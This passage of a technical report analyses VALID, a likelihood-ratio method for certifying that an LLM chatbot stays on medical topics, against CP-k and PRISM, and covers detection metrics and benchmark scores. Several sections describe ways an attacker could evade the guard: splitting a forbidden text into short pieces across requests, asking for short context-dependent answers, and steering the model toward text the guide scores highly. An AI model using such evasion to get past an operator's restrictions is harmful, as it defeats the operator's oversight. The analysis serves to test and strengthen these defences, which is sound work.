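Length normalization also makes the bound looser for long replies. With a fixed limit of 20 bits, the thirty-token OOD reply would have a bound of 10⁻⁵⁴. The difference hardly matters for a single reply, but it matters when an operator wants to bound all unwanted replies together.

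### What VALID took from copyright research

The central inequality and the repeated sampling come from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They wanted to limit the probability that a model reproduces a copyrighted work from its training data. Their reference is a "safe" model trained without access to that work, which could reproduce it only by accident. A model p is "k-near access-free" if, for every work, prompt and output y,

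p(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(y|x)

To get safe models efficiently, Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two halves and train a model on each. If a work occurs only once in the data, one of the two models is trained without it. Their algorithm, CP-k, draws outputs from a third model trained on all the data. It accepts an output only if the log-ratio of its probability under this model to its probability under each of the other two is at most k. They tested CP-k on small photographs after adding many copies of two images to the training data. The filter rejected 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model reproduced either of the added images.

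Emde and colleagues replaced the safe model with a guide that cannot see the prompt. In the copyright setting, a user can paste in a protected text and ask for a copy, and even the safe model will produce one. Vyas and colleagues accept this and compare it to pasting text into a word processor. In a medical chatbot, letting the guide see the prompt would be a serious fault, because an attacker could use the prompt to raise the guide's probability for an unwanted reply.

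VALID also limits the number of attempts. CP-k keeps sampling until it accepts an output, which multiplies its bound by 1/ν(x). Here ν(x) is the share of outputs that pass for prompt x. An attacker could look for a prompt with a tiny ν(x) and make the bound useless. Stopping after T attempts replaces 1/ν(x) with T, which the operator sets.

A smoother version of CP-k accepts doubtful outputs at random, and Emde and colleagues suggest the same change to VALID for future work. VALID would accept a reply with probability 2^(kN) × G(y) / L(y|x), or always if that value exceeds 1. The certificates would stay the same. In the ten-token example, VALID would accept about one in 10,000 draws of the OOD reply, which brings the reply's total probability exactly to the bound of 10⁻¹⁴. The possible benefit is that some medical answers slightly over the limit would reach the user.

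### One wording or every wording

An atomic certificate covers one exact string. Someone who wants instructions for tax fraud will accept any wording, so the operator needs to bound the probability of any reply in F. Adding up the atomic certificates for all the replies in F gives a valid bound. Emde and colleagues write down this sum but call it intractable, because F grows exponentially with reply length and nobody can describe it precisely. They use the largest term instead, which they say can be estimated more precisely from a finite sample.

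Even if the bound on every individual reply is tiny, the sum over all the replies an attacker would accept can be too large to be useful. Suppose that at each of ten positions the attacker would accept any of 10 words, each with a guide probability of 0.01. There are then 10¹⁰ acceptable replies, each with a bound of about 10⁻¹⁴, and the bounds add up to about 10⁻⁴. With 25 acceptable words per position, the bound on each reply is the same, but the sum is about 1, which guarantees nothing. Real sentences allow fewer choices at each position, but they are usually longer than ten tokens.

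The difference affects an example that Emde and colleagues give for operators. A system handles ten requests per second, and its operator can tolerate one reply from the OOD dataset per year. Emde and colleagues recommend a domain certificate of about 10⁻⁹. Ten requests per second is about 315 million per year, so the certificate limits each particular reply to an average of 0.3 appearances per year. But if the dataset contained 1,000 replies, all at the limit, they would appear an average of 315 times per year in total. For a finite dataset, the operator can avoid this problem by choosing k so that the sum of the atomic certificates is small enough.

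For the whole of F, the copyright paper suggests a way to avoid listing the replies. Vyas and colleagues add up their inequality over any set of outputs, so the model's probability of landing in the set is at most 2ᵏ times the safe model's. The same step works for VALID if we consider replies of one length at a time:

P(forbidden reply of N tokens | prompt x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(F_N)

G(F_N) is the probability that the guide writes a forbidden reply of that length. The operator could estimate it by sampling from the guide and counting the forbidden replies.

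The factor 2^(kN) is too large for this to be practical. With k = 2, T = 1 and ten tokens, it is about a million. To show with 95% confidence that the total is below 1%, the operator would need about 300 million samples from the guide with no forbidden reply of that length. At 100 tokens the factor is about 10⁶⁰, which would require more samples than anyone could draw. The factor grows with reply length because the limit is length-normalized, and a fixed limit would keep it constant.

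VALID may well be much safer than these totals suggest, because they assume that every forbidden reply reaches its own bound for the same prompt, which may be impossible. But the published proof does not rule this out, so a domain certificate of 10⁻⁹ does not limit an attacker's chance of getting tax advice to one in a billion.

### A dataset in place of F

Using a finite dataset weakens the domain certificate further. Adding replies to the dataset can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the published ε is a lower bound on the value for F. Emde and colleagues defend the substitution as standard practice in machine learning, where researchers evaluate models on finite test sets.

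That defence works better for averages than for maxima. A sample of 1,000 replies can estimate an average well, but the worst reply in F may be far worse than the worst in the sample. If the replies are independent random draws from one source, the sample supports a weaker claim, that with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of replies from that source have an atomic certificate above the sample maximum. But an attacker would look for those exceptions, or for replies unlike anything in the source.

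The maximum also depends on which texts the researchers count as forbidden. In their newsgroup experiment, Emde and colleagues found that the strings with the highest probability under both models were meaningless repetitions, such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" several times in a row. They therefore report the 99.99th percentile instead of the true maximum. This fits their definition of F, since such strings are of no use to an attacker. But a percentile can leave out a few meaningful replies, so an operator who needs a guarantee should remove the harmless strings by hand and use the true maximum of the rest.

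### A blocklist would get a perfect certificate

The proof requires only that G(y) is never negative. G does not have to be trained on medical text, or even be a language model. Suppose an operator takes 1,000 OOD replies as the dataset and defines G(y) = 0 for those replies and G(y) = 1 for all others. The atomic certificate would be zero for every listed reply and at least 1 for any other, so the domain certificate on the dataset would be zero. VALID would reject the listed replies but accept everything else, so an attacker could defeat it by changing a comma in a listed reply.

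A low ε on a dataset is therefore not enough to show that a system stays on topic. We also need to know that the guide gives low probabilities to unwanted replies outside the dataset. The theorem turns a low G(y) into a limit on what the system can output, but it gives no reason to expect G(y) to be low for any particular text.

VALID's guide is much better than a blocklist in this respect because Emde and colleagues trained it without the OOD dataset. If it gives low probabilities to general-knowledge answers it has never seen, it will probably do the same for similar answers outside the dataset. This is ordinary test evidence, and it weakens as the unwanted text becomes less like the test data or more like the training data.

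Emde and colleagues argue that a guide trained only on ID text gives replies in F probabilities that decrease exponentially with length. This alone proves little, since any language model's probability for a medical answer also falls roughly exponentially with length. To distinguish OOD replies from ID ones, the guide's probability must fall faster for OOD replies. The paper's medical measurements suggest that it does, because the gap between ID and OOD replies widens as replies get longer.

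In theory, a perfect guide would give zero probability to everything in F, so all the atomic certificates in F and their sum would be zero. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that VALID depends heavily on how close the real guide is to this ideal. They also concede that a small guide may have limited understanding of meaning and usually cannot distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. A medical guide might give almost the same probability to "take with alcohol" as to "do not take with alcohol". VALID may therefore keep a chatbot on medical subjects without making its medical advice any safer.

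### A guide that cannot see the question

The bound holds for every prompt because the guide does not take the prompt as input, but this also means that the probability it gives a reply cannot depend on whether the reply fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that replies "Once a year." The guide gives this reply the same probability whether the user asked how often a tax report is due, where it is a sensible answer, or how often to shower, where it is bad advice.

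The certificate remains true because F is a set of replies and "Once a year" belongs to the target domain. F cannot be defined to forbid a reply only when it follows a particular question, so an operator cannot use it to keep the chatbot from answering questions about showering.

Emde and colleagues suggest fine-tuning L to be as explicit as possible, so that its answer would mention showering and the guide could classify it as OOD. This should help with ordinary users, but it relies on L's training. A user can ask for a three-word answer, and the certificate does not guarantee that L will refuse.

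The medical experiments also exclude many of the replies for which this matters most. Emde and colleagues removed general-knowledge answers that were not clearly OOD, such as "10 million people every year", which could describe the prevalence of a disease. They also focused on replies of at least ten tokens, reasoning that modern language models tend to write long answers. These choices make the labels more reliable, but the results provide little evidence about short replies whose meaning depends on the question.

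### Several prompts and attacks on the guide

Short replies are also a problem when a user can send many requests. The probability that n requests produce one exact string y is at most n × ε(y). But a user can also ask for a long text in pieces, each with a higher bound than the whole text. With the numbers from the ten-token example, a thirty-token OOD reply has a bound of 10⁻⁴², while each of ten three-token pieces has a bound of 6 × 10⁻⁵. Pieces that look like ordinary medical text would have even higher bounds.

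The copyright guarantee has a similar weakness. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) notes that near access-freeness gives no guarantee when a user sends many prompts, and proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying. The proof concerns copyright and does not transfer directly to VALID. But both methods bound only the outputs of single requests, so an operator worried about longer conversations also has to check the assembled text.

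An attacker might also target the guide indirectly, by getting L to include material in its reply that the guide scores highly. Emde and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider success unlikely. The attacker sees only whether a reply passes, not the guide's scores or weights, and the guide has never learned to write the harmful content that would make up the rest of the reply. The theorem does not depend on these practical obstacles. If an attacker did find such a reply, its probability would still stay below 2^(kN) × T × G(y), but that limit could be above 1 if G(y) were high enough.

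## False positive and true positive rates

A certificate limits how often VALID can return an unwanted reply, but an operator also needs to know how many good answers it will reject. Researchers measure this by running a detector on texts from known sources and counting its mistakes.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran one such test with mathematics in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*. Their method, PRISM, keeps VALID's check but uses a pretrained language model, fine-tuned for the task, as the guide. They had noticed that VALID often accepted mathematics when its guide was trained on 200,000 medical question-answer pairs, so they collected 900 mathematics items as OOD text and compared them with medical ones. The detector scores replies and has one attempt (T = 1), so the user gets no answer if it rejects a reply. The table shows the results for VALID.

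| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD (mathematics) | 849 true positives | 51 false negatives | 900 |
| ID (medical) | 64 false positives | 936 true negatives | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of OOD texts that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID texts that it rejects. VALID had a TPR of 849/900 = 0.943 and an FPR of 64/1,000 = 0.064. All four versions of PRISM did better, with a TPR of at least 0.997 and an FPR of at most 0.004, but their guides were also trained on 20,000 OOD replies, while VALID's guide was trained on none.

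### Which class is positive

These definitions treat OOD text as the positive class because the detector should flag it. Many papers treat ID data as positive instead. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) describes this as the usual convention, and Liu and colleagues follow it for text. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the image detector ODIN, used it early on, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* also treats OOD as positive, as this report does.

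Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warn that two papers can report different quantities under the same name, depending on whether they treat OOD or ID as the positive class. A common example is FPR95, the FPR at 95% TPR. If OOD is positive, the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD texts, and FPR95 is the share of ID texts wrongly rejected. If ID is positive, the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID texts, and FPR95 is the share of OOD texts wrongly accepted. Suppose a detector catches 60% of OOD texts when it rejects 5% of ID texts, and has to reject 30% of ID texts to catch 95% of OOD texts. Its FPR95 is 0.30 under the first convention and 0.40 under the second.

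The PRISM paper uses two opposite conventions for false positives. Its metrics section defines the FPR as unintended rejections of valid medical questions, but its appendix on the mathematics test describes false positives as OOD samples classified as ID. The tables follow the metrics section. Emde and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing "false rejection rate" and "true rejection rate".

### From a score to a threshold

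Each threshold gives one TPR and one FPR, and both rise from 0 to 1 as the threshold moves from rejecting nothing to rejecting everything. Plotting the TPR against the FPR gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. VALID's AUROC on the mathematics test was 0.982. The AUROC doesn't depend on how many ID and OOD texts the test contains, because each rate is computed from only one of the two groups.

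A detector with a high AUROC can still have a high error rate at the threshold an operator needs. Li and colleagues trained a linear detector to separate supported from unsupported requests to a bank. It reached an AUROC of 0.958, but at the threshold that caught 95% of the unsupported requests, it also rejected 18% of the supported ones.

AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors in opposite orders. On posts from the forum 4chan, *AP-OOD* reports an AUROC of 0.880 for its own detector and 0.651 for perplexity, but its detector had the worse FPR95, 0.883 compared with 0.727. A detector can rank most pairs of texts correctly and still misplace a small group of texts so badly that reaching a 95% true positive rate produces many false positives.

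The AUROC also doesn't determine where an operator should set the threshold. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) tests classifiers that distinguish AI-written text from human writing. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.995 on local news, a domain it had not been trained for, but its default threshold of 0.5 was badly wrong there. The paper suggests fixing the threshold on validation data from the original domain.

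One way to choose a threshold is to maximise Youden's J:

J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that rejects texts at random. For VALID on the mathematics test, J is 0.943 − 0.064 = 0.879. In their own medical experiment, which used general-knowledge answers as OOD text, Emde and colleagues found that J was highest at k = 5.35, where the TPR was 0.99 and the FPR was 0.01.

J gives both rates equal weight, which may not suit a service that receives few OOD requests. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests lead to OOD replies. At VALID's rates on the mathematics test, the detector would correctly reject about 94 replies and wrongly reject about 634, so 87% of its rejections would be mistakes. Maximising J here means treating one missed OOD reply as 99 times as bad as one rejected medical answer. An operator who disagrees with that weighting should choose a different threshold.

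### F1 and the mix of test texts

Many papers also report F1, which combines the TPR with precision, the share of rejected texts that really are OOD:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For VALID on the mathematics test, F1 = 1,698 / (1,698 + 64 + 51) = 0.937, which matches the published figure.

Because F1 uses counts from both groups, it changes with the mix of texts even if the detector doesn't. With 100 OOD texts instead of 900 and the same two rates, there would be about 94 true positives and 6 false negatives, but still 64 false positives, so F1 would fall to about 0.73. If ID were the positive class, F1 on that smaller test would be about 0.96. The PRISM paper includes another test with only 100 OOD texts, so its F1 scores are not comparable between the two tests.

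The description of the mathematics test doesn't give the number of medical texts, n, but n can be calculated from this dependence. One baseline, which used a Llama model without fine-tuning as its guide, rejected every text. It therefore had 900 true positives and no false negatives, and every medical text was a false positive. Its F1 was 0.643, so 1,800 / (1,800 + n) = 0.643 and n ≈ 1,000.

The same baseline shows how misleading F1 can be. Its AUROC on the mathematics test was 0.063, so it nearly always ranked medical texts as more foreign than mathematics. Most thresholds would therefore reject a larger share of medical texts than of mathematics, giving a negative J. Rejecting everything gives J = 0, which was apparently the best option. On the paper's main test, the same model detected 19.6% of OOD replies and rejected 3.1% of medical ones. This is weak but better than rejecting everything,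 yet its F1 was only 0.319, about half the score for rejecting everything on the mathematics test.

### How much a test set can show

A measured rate comes from a finite sample, so the true rate may be higher or lower. If a detector's true FPR is p, the probability that it makes no mistakes on n independent ID texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

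p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A detector that flags none of 1,000 in-distribution texts could still have a true FPR of about 0.3%. Similarly, a detector that catches all 100 OOD texts in a test could still have a true TPR of only about 97%.

VALID missed 51 of 900 texts on the mathematics test, which puts its TPR between roughly 0.93 and 0.96, so sampling error alone cannot explain the gap between VALID and PRISM. Sampling error could explain the differences among the PRISM versions. One version had an FPR of 0.001 and another had 0, a difference of a single medical text. The paper gives the FPR of its best version as 0.001 in the table and 0.0 in the text.

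The 3/n rule assumes that the texts are independent. A hundred passages from *King Lear* share characters, vocabulary and verse, so they provide less evidence about Shakespeare's other plays than a hundred passages drawn at random from those plays.

Sampling error affects the AUROC too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) replaces the measured FPR with a higher value, set so that, with a chosen probability such as 99%, the true FPR is no higher than the corrected one at any threshold. On image benchmarks, the correction typically lowered the AUROC by one or two percentage points. This is a small drop for a single detector, but the leading methods on such benchmarks often differ by less than one point. The correction applies only to the ID data, so the corrected curve still uses the measured TPR.

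### Thresholds tuned on the test set

Researchers overstate performance if they choose the threshold on the same texts they use to report the result, because part of that threshold's advantage is luck. If a score is pure noise, the true J is 0 at every threshold, but researchers who test it on 100 ID and 100 OOD texts and then pick the best threshold will find a J of about 0.09 on average. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the average falls to about 0.03.

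More seriously, tuning uses information about the OOD source that an operator won't have. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured the effect of this for ODIN on images. They used CIFAR-10 as the ID set, and their OOD sets included LSUN (photographs of scenes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table shows their results, converted to the convention used here.

| How the threshold was chosen | FPR | TPR on LSUN | TPR on SVHN |
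|---|---|---|---|
| Separately on each OOD test set | 4.4% for LSUN, 18.5% for SVHN | 95.6% | 81.5% |
| On ID images, to reject 5% | 5.0% | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| On a different OOD set (CIFAR-100) | 19.6% | 98.1% | 83.0% |

With a separate threshold for each test set, the detector appears to catch nearly all LSUN images while rejecting few ID images, and most SVHN images while rejecting more ID images. But a deployed detector has only one threshold. If the operator sets it to reject 5% of ID images, the detector misses half of the SVHN images. If the operator sets it using CIFAR-100, the detector catches most LSUN and SVHN images but rejects nearly a fifth of the ID images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on ID data or a separate OOD set and using it for every test.

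Researchers can tune other settings on the test set as well. *Semantic Role Labeling Guided Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023), a paper on text, states that its researchers chose all hyperparameters by their AUROC and FPR95 on the test sets, so its results are closer to a best case than to a forecast for a new corpus. Zhang and colleagues say they fixed PRISM's thresholds on validation data, but the threshold for the same VALID model is 4.8 on their main test and 4.3 on the mathematics test. The mathematics results may therefore also reflect some tuning on the test set.

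### Measured rates and proved bounds

VALID's FPR of 0.064 was measured on one set of medical texts, whereas conformal calibration gives a proven limit on the FPR that holds on average for new ID texts. Li and colleagues certify a limit on how often the detector rejects supported requests and also measure how often it does so, but they measure the TPR without certifying a limit on it.

An output bound applies to a single reply, so it doesn't determine the false positive or true positive rate. Emde and colleagues set VALID's threshold to reject 10% of ID replies and found that 95% of the OOD replies had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. The bound on each of those replies is proven, but the 95% was measured on the OOD test sets and could be much lower for replies from another source.

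A reply can count as a detection error and still have a tight bound. For example, if a prompt caused the check to accept the OOD reply from the ten-token example, that reply would count as a false negative in a test, but its bound of 10⁻¹⁴ would still hold.

A correct rejection can come with a weak bound. Suppose the general model gives a short OOD reply a probability of 0.2 and the bound is 0.1. VALID rejects the reply, which counts as a true positive. But under this bound, another prompt could still produce the same reply up to one time in ten. The TPR covers only the prompts and replies in the test, so an attacker who finds such a prompt can succeed far more often than the TPR suggests.

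## The constriction ratio and the cost of a tight bound

Any long text is improbable, so a small bound on a reply's probability does not by itself show that the certificate adds protection. Emde and colleagues certified 95% of OOD replies below 10⁻¹⁰. But if the general model L gives the tokens of a twenty-token reply an average probability of 0.3, the whole reply has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ without a certificate, which is already below that bound.

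The constriction ratio (CR) therefore compares the bound with the general model. Emde and colleagues define it as

CR(y) = ε_L(y) / ε_M(y)

where ε_M(y) is the atomic certificate of the complete system M, and ε_L(y) is the tightest certificate for L on its own. A ratio of 1,000 means that the limit on the system is 1,000 times lower than the limit on L. For OOD replies, higher is better.

### A stand-in for the missing certificate

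The numerator should be the highest probability that L assigns to y under any prompt. Nobody can compute this, and the only certificate for L is the trivial bound of 1, so Emde and colleagues use L(y|x) instead, where x is the prompt paired with y in the dataset, such as the question that y answers. An attacker may find a prompt that makes y much more likely, so this choice makes L look safer than it is, and the published ratios are too low.

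They could be far too low. If a user asks L to repeat a text word for word, L(y|x) may be close to 1. For the twenty-token reply with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the ratio would then be about 10¹⁰ instead of 0.35. But a user who can paste in the whole reply already has it, so this example exaggerates the benefit. The prompts that matter are those that get tax advice for someone who doesn't have it yet, and their ratios probably fall between these two values.

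A constriction ratio of 10²⁴ means that no prompt can make the system return the reply with more than 10⁻²⁴ times the probability that L gives it on the ordinary prompt. The ratio is easy to misread as a comparison of the system and L on the same prompt, where a single-attempt system returns a reply either as often as L does or never.

### The ratio as a margin over the threshold

Let r be the log-ratio per token, which VALID compares with k:

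r = (1/N) × log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)]

Dividing L(y|x) by the certified bound, 2^(kN) × T × G(y), and taking logarithms gives

log₂ CR = N(r − k) − log₂ T

In the ten-token example, log₂ CR is 10 × (3.32 − 2) = 13.2 for the OOD reply, a ratio of about 10,000, and 10 × (1 − 2) = −10 for the ID reply, a ratio of about 1/1,000.

This formula has two consequences that Emde and colleagues do not state. With one attempt, the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when r exceeds k, which is also when VALID rejects the reply. The share of OOD replies with a ratio above 1 is then the true positive rate (TPR), and the share of ID replies above 1 is the false positive rate (FPR), so a median OOD ratio above 1 shows only that the detector catches at least half of the OOD replies. With more attempts, a rejected reply can have a ratio slightly below 1. At T = 5, for example, r must exceed k by 0.23 bits for a ten-token reply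 to have a ratio above 1.

The logarithm of the ratio also grows with length. A margin of 1.32 bits per token gives a ratio of about 10⁴ for ten tokens, 10¹² for thirty and 10⁵¹ for 128. Medians from two corpora are therefore not comparable if their texts differ in length. The medians for Shakespeare and newsgroups are higher than the medical one, but every reply in those two tests has 128 tokens, while most medical OOD replies have fewer than 40. Dividing log₂ CR by N would remove most of this effect.

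In the Shakespeare and newsgroup tests, the ratio was also highest for the OOD replies that L was most likely to generate. Emde and colleagues consider this favourable because a bound matters most for those replies. However, the pattern follows partly from the ratio's definition, which has L(y|x) as the numerator.

### Results on medical answers

On the medical test, Emde and colleagues first set the threshold to reject 10% of the ID answers. The median log₁₀ CR was 24.23, and 99% of the OOD answers had a value above 6.30. At k = 5.35, the threshold with the highest Youden's J, the FPR was 1% and the median log₁₀ CR was 19.00.

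Lowering the threshold made the median bound about 100,000 times tighter but rejected nine more medical answers in every hundred. It could catch few additional OOD replies, because VALID already caught 99% of them. For a typical reply, the tighter bound is not worth the extra rejections. A service that handles ten requests per second receives about 3 × 10¹⁰ requests in a century, so a bound of 10⁻³⁵ has no practical advantage over one of 10⁻³⁰. A lower threshold is useful only for the few replies whose bounds are still weak.

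Those are mostly short replies. In the ten-token example, the bound for N tokens was 0.2ᴺ for ID text and 0.04ᴺ for OOD text, so a twenty-token medical answer and a ten-token OOD reply would both have a bound of about 10⁻¹⁴. SQuAD answers tend to be shorter than PubMedQA answers, so the two sets of bounds overlap more in the medical test than in the Shakespeare and newsgroup tests, which makes VALID look less selective than it is.

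To correct for this, Emde and colleagues resampled both datasets to have the same distribution of lengths, between 15 and 38 tokens. The OOD bounds became tighter and the ID bounds looser, so the two sets separated much better. This result supports their explanation, but the resampling leaves out 42% of the OOD replies, including all those with 10 to 14 tokens, and a deployed system would still have to handle short replies.

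### Results on replies that the model writes

These results come from replies in the datasets, but a deployed system checks replies that L writes, so Emde and colleagues also applied VALID to L's own answers to the questions. The table shows the log₁₀ constriction ratios they found for OOD replies at several false positive rates. The last column follows from the rule that, with one attempt, VALID rejects a reply if its ratio is above 1.

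| FPR | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Implied TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −449 | −54 | 6 | 10–50% |
| 1% | −198 | −10 | 43 | 10–50% |
| 5% | −42 | 18 | 162 | 50–90% |
| 10% | −8 | 33 | 229 | 50–90% |
| 20% | 3 | 50 | 302 | at least 90% |
| 50% | 15 | 89 | 477 | at least 90% |

At an FPR of 10%, the median is 33, compared with 24 for the dataset replies, probably because L writes longer answers than SQuAD contains. But VALID now misses at least 10% of the OOD replies, up from at most 1%. At an FPR of 1%, it misses at least half of them.

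Emde and colleagues describe the separation on generated replies as strong and report the best classification at a median ratio of 10⁴⁰. According to the table, reaching that median requires rejecting between 10% and 20% of medical answers, compared with 1% at the best threshold for dataset replies. The labels are less certain for generated replies, which count as OOD because of the questions that prompted them. Some of the misses may be replies that would fit in a medical answer.

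### One reply can set the threshold

An operator will usually start with an acceptable risk, ε, and then ask how many good answers the system must reject to meet it. Emde and colleagues choose k so that the largest atomic certificate in the OOD dataset equals ε. With g again as the geometric mean of the guide's token probabilities for a reply, that reply allows a threshold of at most

k = log₂(1/g) − [log₂(1/ε) + log₂ T] / N

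The lowest of these limits becomes the threshold for every reply. The table shows the limits for invented replies in which the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, with T = 1.

| Reply length | Highest k for ε = 10⁻⁵ | Highest k for ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 10 tokens | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 tokens | 1.1 | −4.4 |

A single three-token reply in the dataset would make the stricter certificate almost useless. At k = −4.4, VALID accepts a medical answer only if the small guide model assigns its tokens, on average, more than 20 times the probability that Llama 3 does, even though Llama 3 is given the question. Restricting the test to replies of at least ten tokens therefore lets VALID meet the domain certificate while rejecting far fewer medical answers.

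With that restriction and one attempt per request, Emde and colleagues reached a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ at an FPR of 15%. A smaller ε requires a lower k, which raises the FPR.

Allowing more attempts lowers the FPR. With five attempts (T = 5) and any threshold above 2, the FPR fell by about half, while the bound rose only fivefold. The benefit disappears as the temperature approaches zero, because L then keeps repeating the same reply.

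In the PRISM paper, Zhang and colleagues recommend making as many attempts as response time allows. They consider false positives and the bound but overlook true positives. Each extra attempt also gives a reply to an OOD request another chance to pass the check. If each reply to a tax question had an independent 1% chance of passing, five attempts would raise the chance of an answer to about 5%.

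### Accuracy under a certificate

A false positive rate doesn't show whether the rejected answers were correct, so Emde and colleagues also measured benchmark accuracy under a certificate. They call the result PubMedQA@ε. Each of the benchmark's 1,000 items has a research abstract, a question with the answer yes, no or maybe, and a longer written answer. An item counts as correct if it passes two separate tests:

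1. L gives the correct short answer the highest probability among the choices.
2. VALID accepts the dataset's written answer at the threshold that gives a domain certificate of ε.

Without a certificate, L scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. At the looser setting, VALID therefore accepted the written answer for about 91% of the questions L got right, compared with about 65% at the stricter setting.

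The benchmark doesn't measure how often users would get a correct answer. VALID checks the dataset's answers instead of replies generated by L, and L's wording could pass more or less often. The dataset's answers also come from the same source as the guide's training data, which probably makes them easier to accept.

A test on different medical questions suggests that the second concern is serious. Emde and colleagues selected subjects such as anatomy, virology and clinical knowledge from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The score was 37.1% at ε = 1 and 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. They attribute the low scores to a domain shift, because the guide assigns some of the exam answers about as low a likelihood as OOD text, and expect that training the guide on similar questions would help.

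Both benchmarks use SQuAD as OOD text, so the constriction ratio can be used to compare their scores at nearly the same threshold. The system scored 37% on MMLU with a median log₁₀ CR of about 20, but 70% on PubMedQA with a slightly stricter 21.6. Loosening the threshold to a median of 5 raised the MMLU score to 65%, so VALID had rejected many answers to questions that L got right.

The median and the maximum differ widely in the same test. One OOD reply has a bound of 1, so the domain certificate has ε = 1 and excludes nothing. Yet the score of 37% corresponds to a median bound about 10²⁰ times lower than L's own probability.

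### A second measurement of VALID

Zhang and colleagues repeated the PubMedQA benchmark with a guide that Emde's group had released, and got much lower scores. They also tested the four versions of PRISM, which differ in how they train the guide. The table also lists the median constriction ratio (CR) from the paper's main test. Without a certificate, L scored 73.4% in the original experiment and 72.5% in the repeat.

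| Guide | Reported median CR | Score at ε = 10⁻⁵ | Score at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, original experiment | – | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, repeated by Zhang and colleagues | 155 | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 14,997 | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM, negative preference optimization | 94 | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| PRISM, direct preference optimization | 48 | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM, binary classification | 3,217 | 72.4% | 72.4% |

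The PRISM paper defines its median CR as a plain ratio of two bounds, but the published values must be logarithms, because a guide without fine-tuning has a value of −364.81 and a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. The formula predicts a negative logarithm for that guide, which caught only 19.6% of OOD replies. Zhang and colleagues do not state the base, so VALID's value of 155 could mean a ratio of 10¹⁵⁵, 10⁶⁸ or 10⁴⁷, depending on whether they used base 10, e or 2.

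The median is a poor guide to the benchmark scores because the benchmark threshold depends on the worst OOD reply rather than a typical one. Gradient ascent has a median almost five times that of binary classification but scores 27 points lower at ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

### Why the two measurements differ

The general model cannot explain VALID's lower scores, because the results without a certificate are less than one point apart. The guide also seems to behave similarly on medical answers in both papers. Emde and colleagues measured an FPR of 1% at k = 5.35, while Zhang and colleagues measured 2.7% at k = 4.8 on their main test and 6.4% at k = 4.3 on the mathematics test. One guide applied to the same medical answers would produce a similar rise in FPR as the threshold falls.

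The OOD set is a more likely cause, since it determines which threshold corresponds to a given ε. The PRISM paper does not specify the OOD set for this benchmark. Its main test combines SQuAD with ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and Magpie, a set of synthetic conversations. The paper reports removing replies shorter than ten tokens only from SQuAD, and says some medical conversations may remain in Magpie. One very short reply, or one medical answer labelled as OOD, would be enough to lower the threshold.

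VALID's repeated score at ε = 10⁻⁵ is already lower than its original score at 10⁻¹⁰, so the repeat must have used a lower threshold. If the OOD set fully explains the difference, its effect must be large enough that, at the original threshold for 10⁻¹⁰, the worst reply in the new set has a bound above 10⁻⁵.

Tightening ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ lowers the threshold by 16.6/N bits, where N is the length of the reply that sets it, so the threshold changes more when that reply is short. The share of correctly answered questions that also passed VALID's check fell from 91% to 65% in the original experiment and from 44% to below 1% in the repeat. The steep drop in the repeat suggests that a short reply set its threshold.

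Another test in the PRISM paper shows how much the rejection rate can depend on the OOD set. With real chatbot conversations from LMSYS-Chat as OOD text, VALID had to reject more than half of the medical answers at every ε up to 1. With SQuAD, it had to reject only 15% for a certificate of 10⁻⁵.

The evidence is still indirect, and other differences may have contributed. Emde and colleagues released two medical guides, one trained on the dataset's answers and the other on replies from Llama 3, and the PRISM paper does not specify which it used. The benchmark prompts may also have differed. For example, if only the repeat's prompts included the research abstract, L would have assigned the written answers a higher probability and VALID would have rejected more of them. Running both released guides on both OOD sets, with the same prompts and minimum reply length, would show how much each difference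 matters.

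## Choosing and training the guide model

VALID's theorem holds for any guide model, but the guide determines how tight the bounds are and how many medical answers pass the check. Emde and colleagues train VALID's guide from scratch on ID text alone, while Zhang and colleagues fine-tune PRISM's pretrained guide on both ID and OOD replies.

### Training from scratch on ID text

Emde and colleagues use GPT-2's architecture for the guide model but start from random weights. Their medical guide has 184 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in the general model L. They train it first on the 200,000 PubMedQA pairs, then on L's answers to half of the questions, so that it also fits the wording it will score. The second stage leaves out the questions because VALID scores replies without the prompt. Both stages together take about two hours on eight H100 GPUs.

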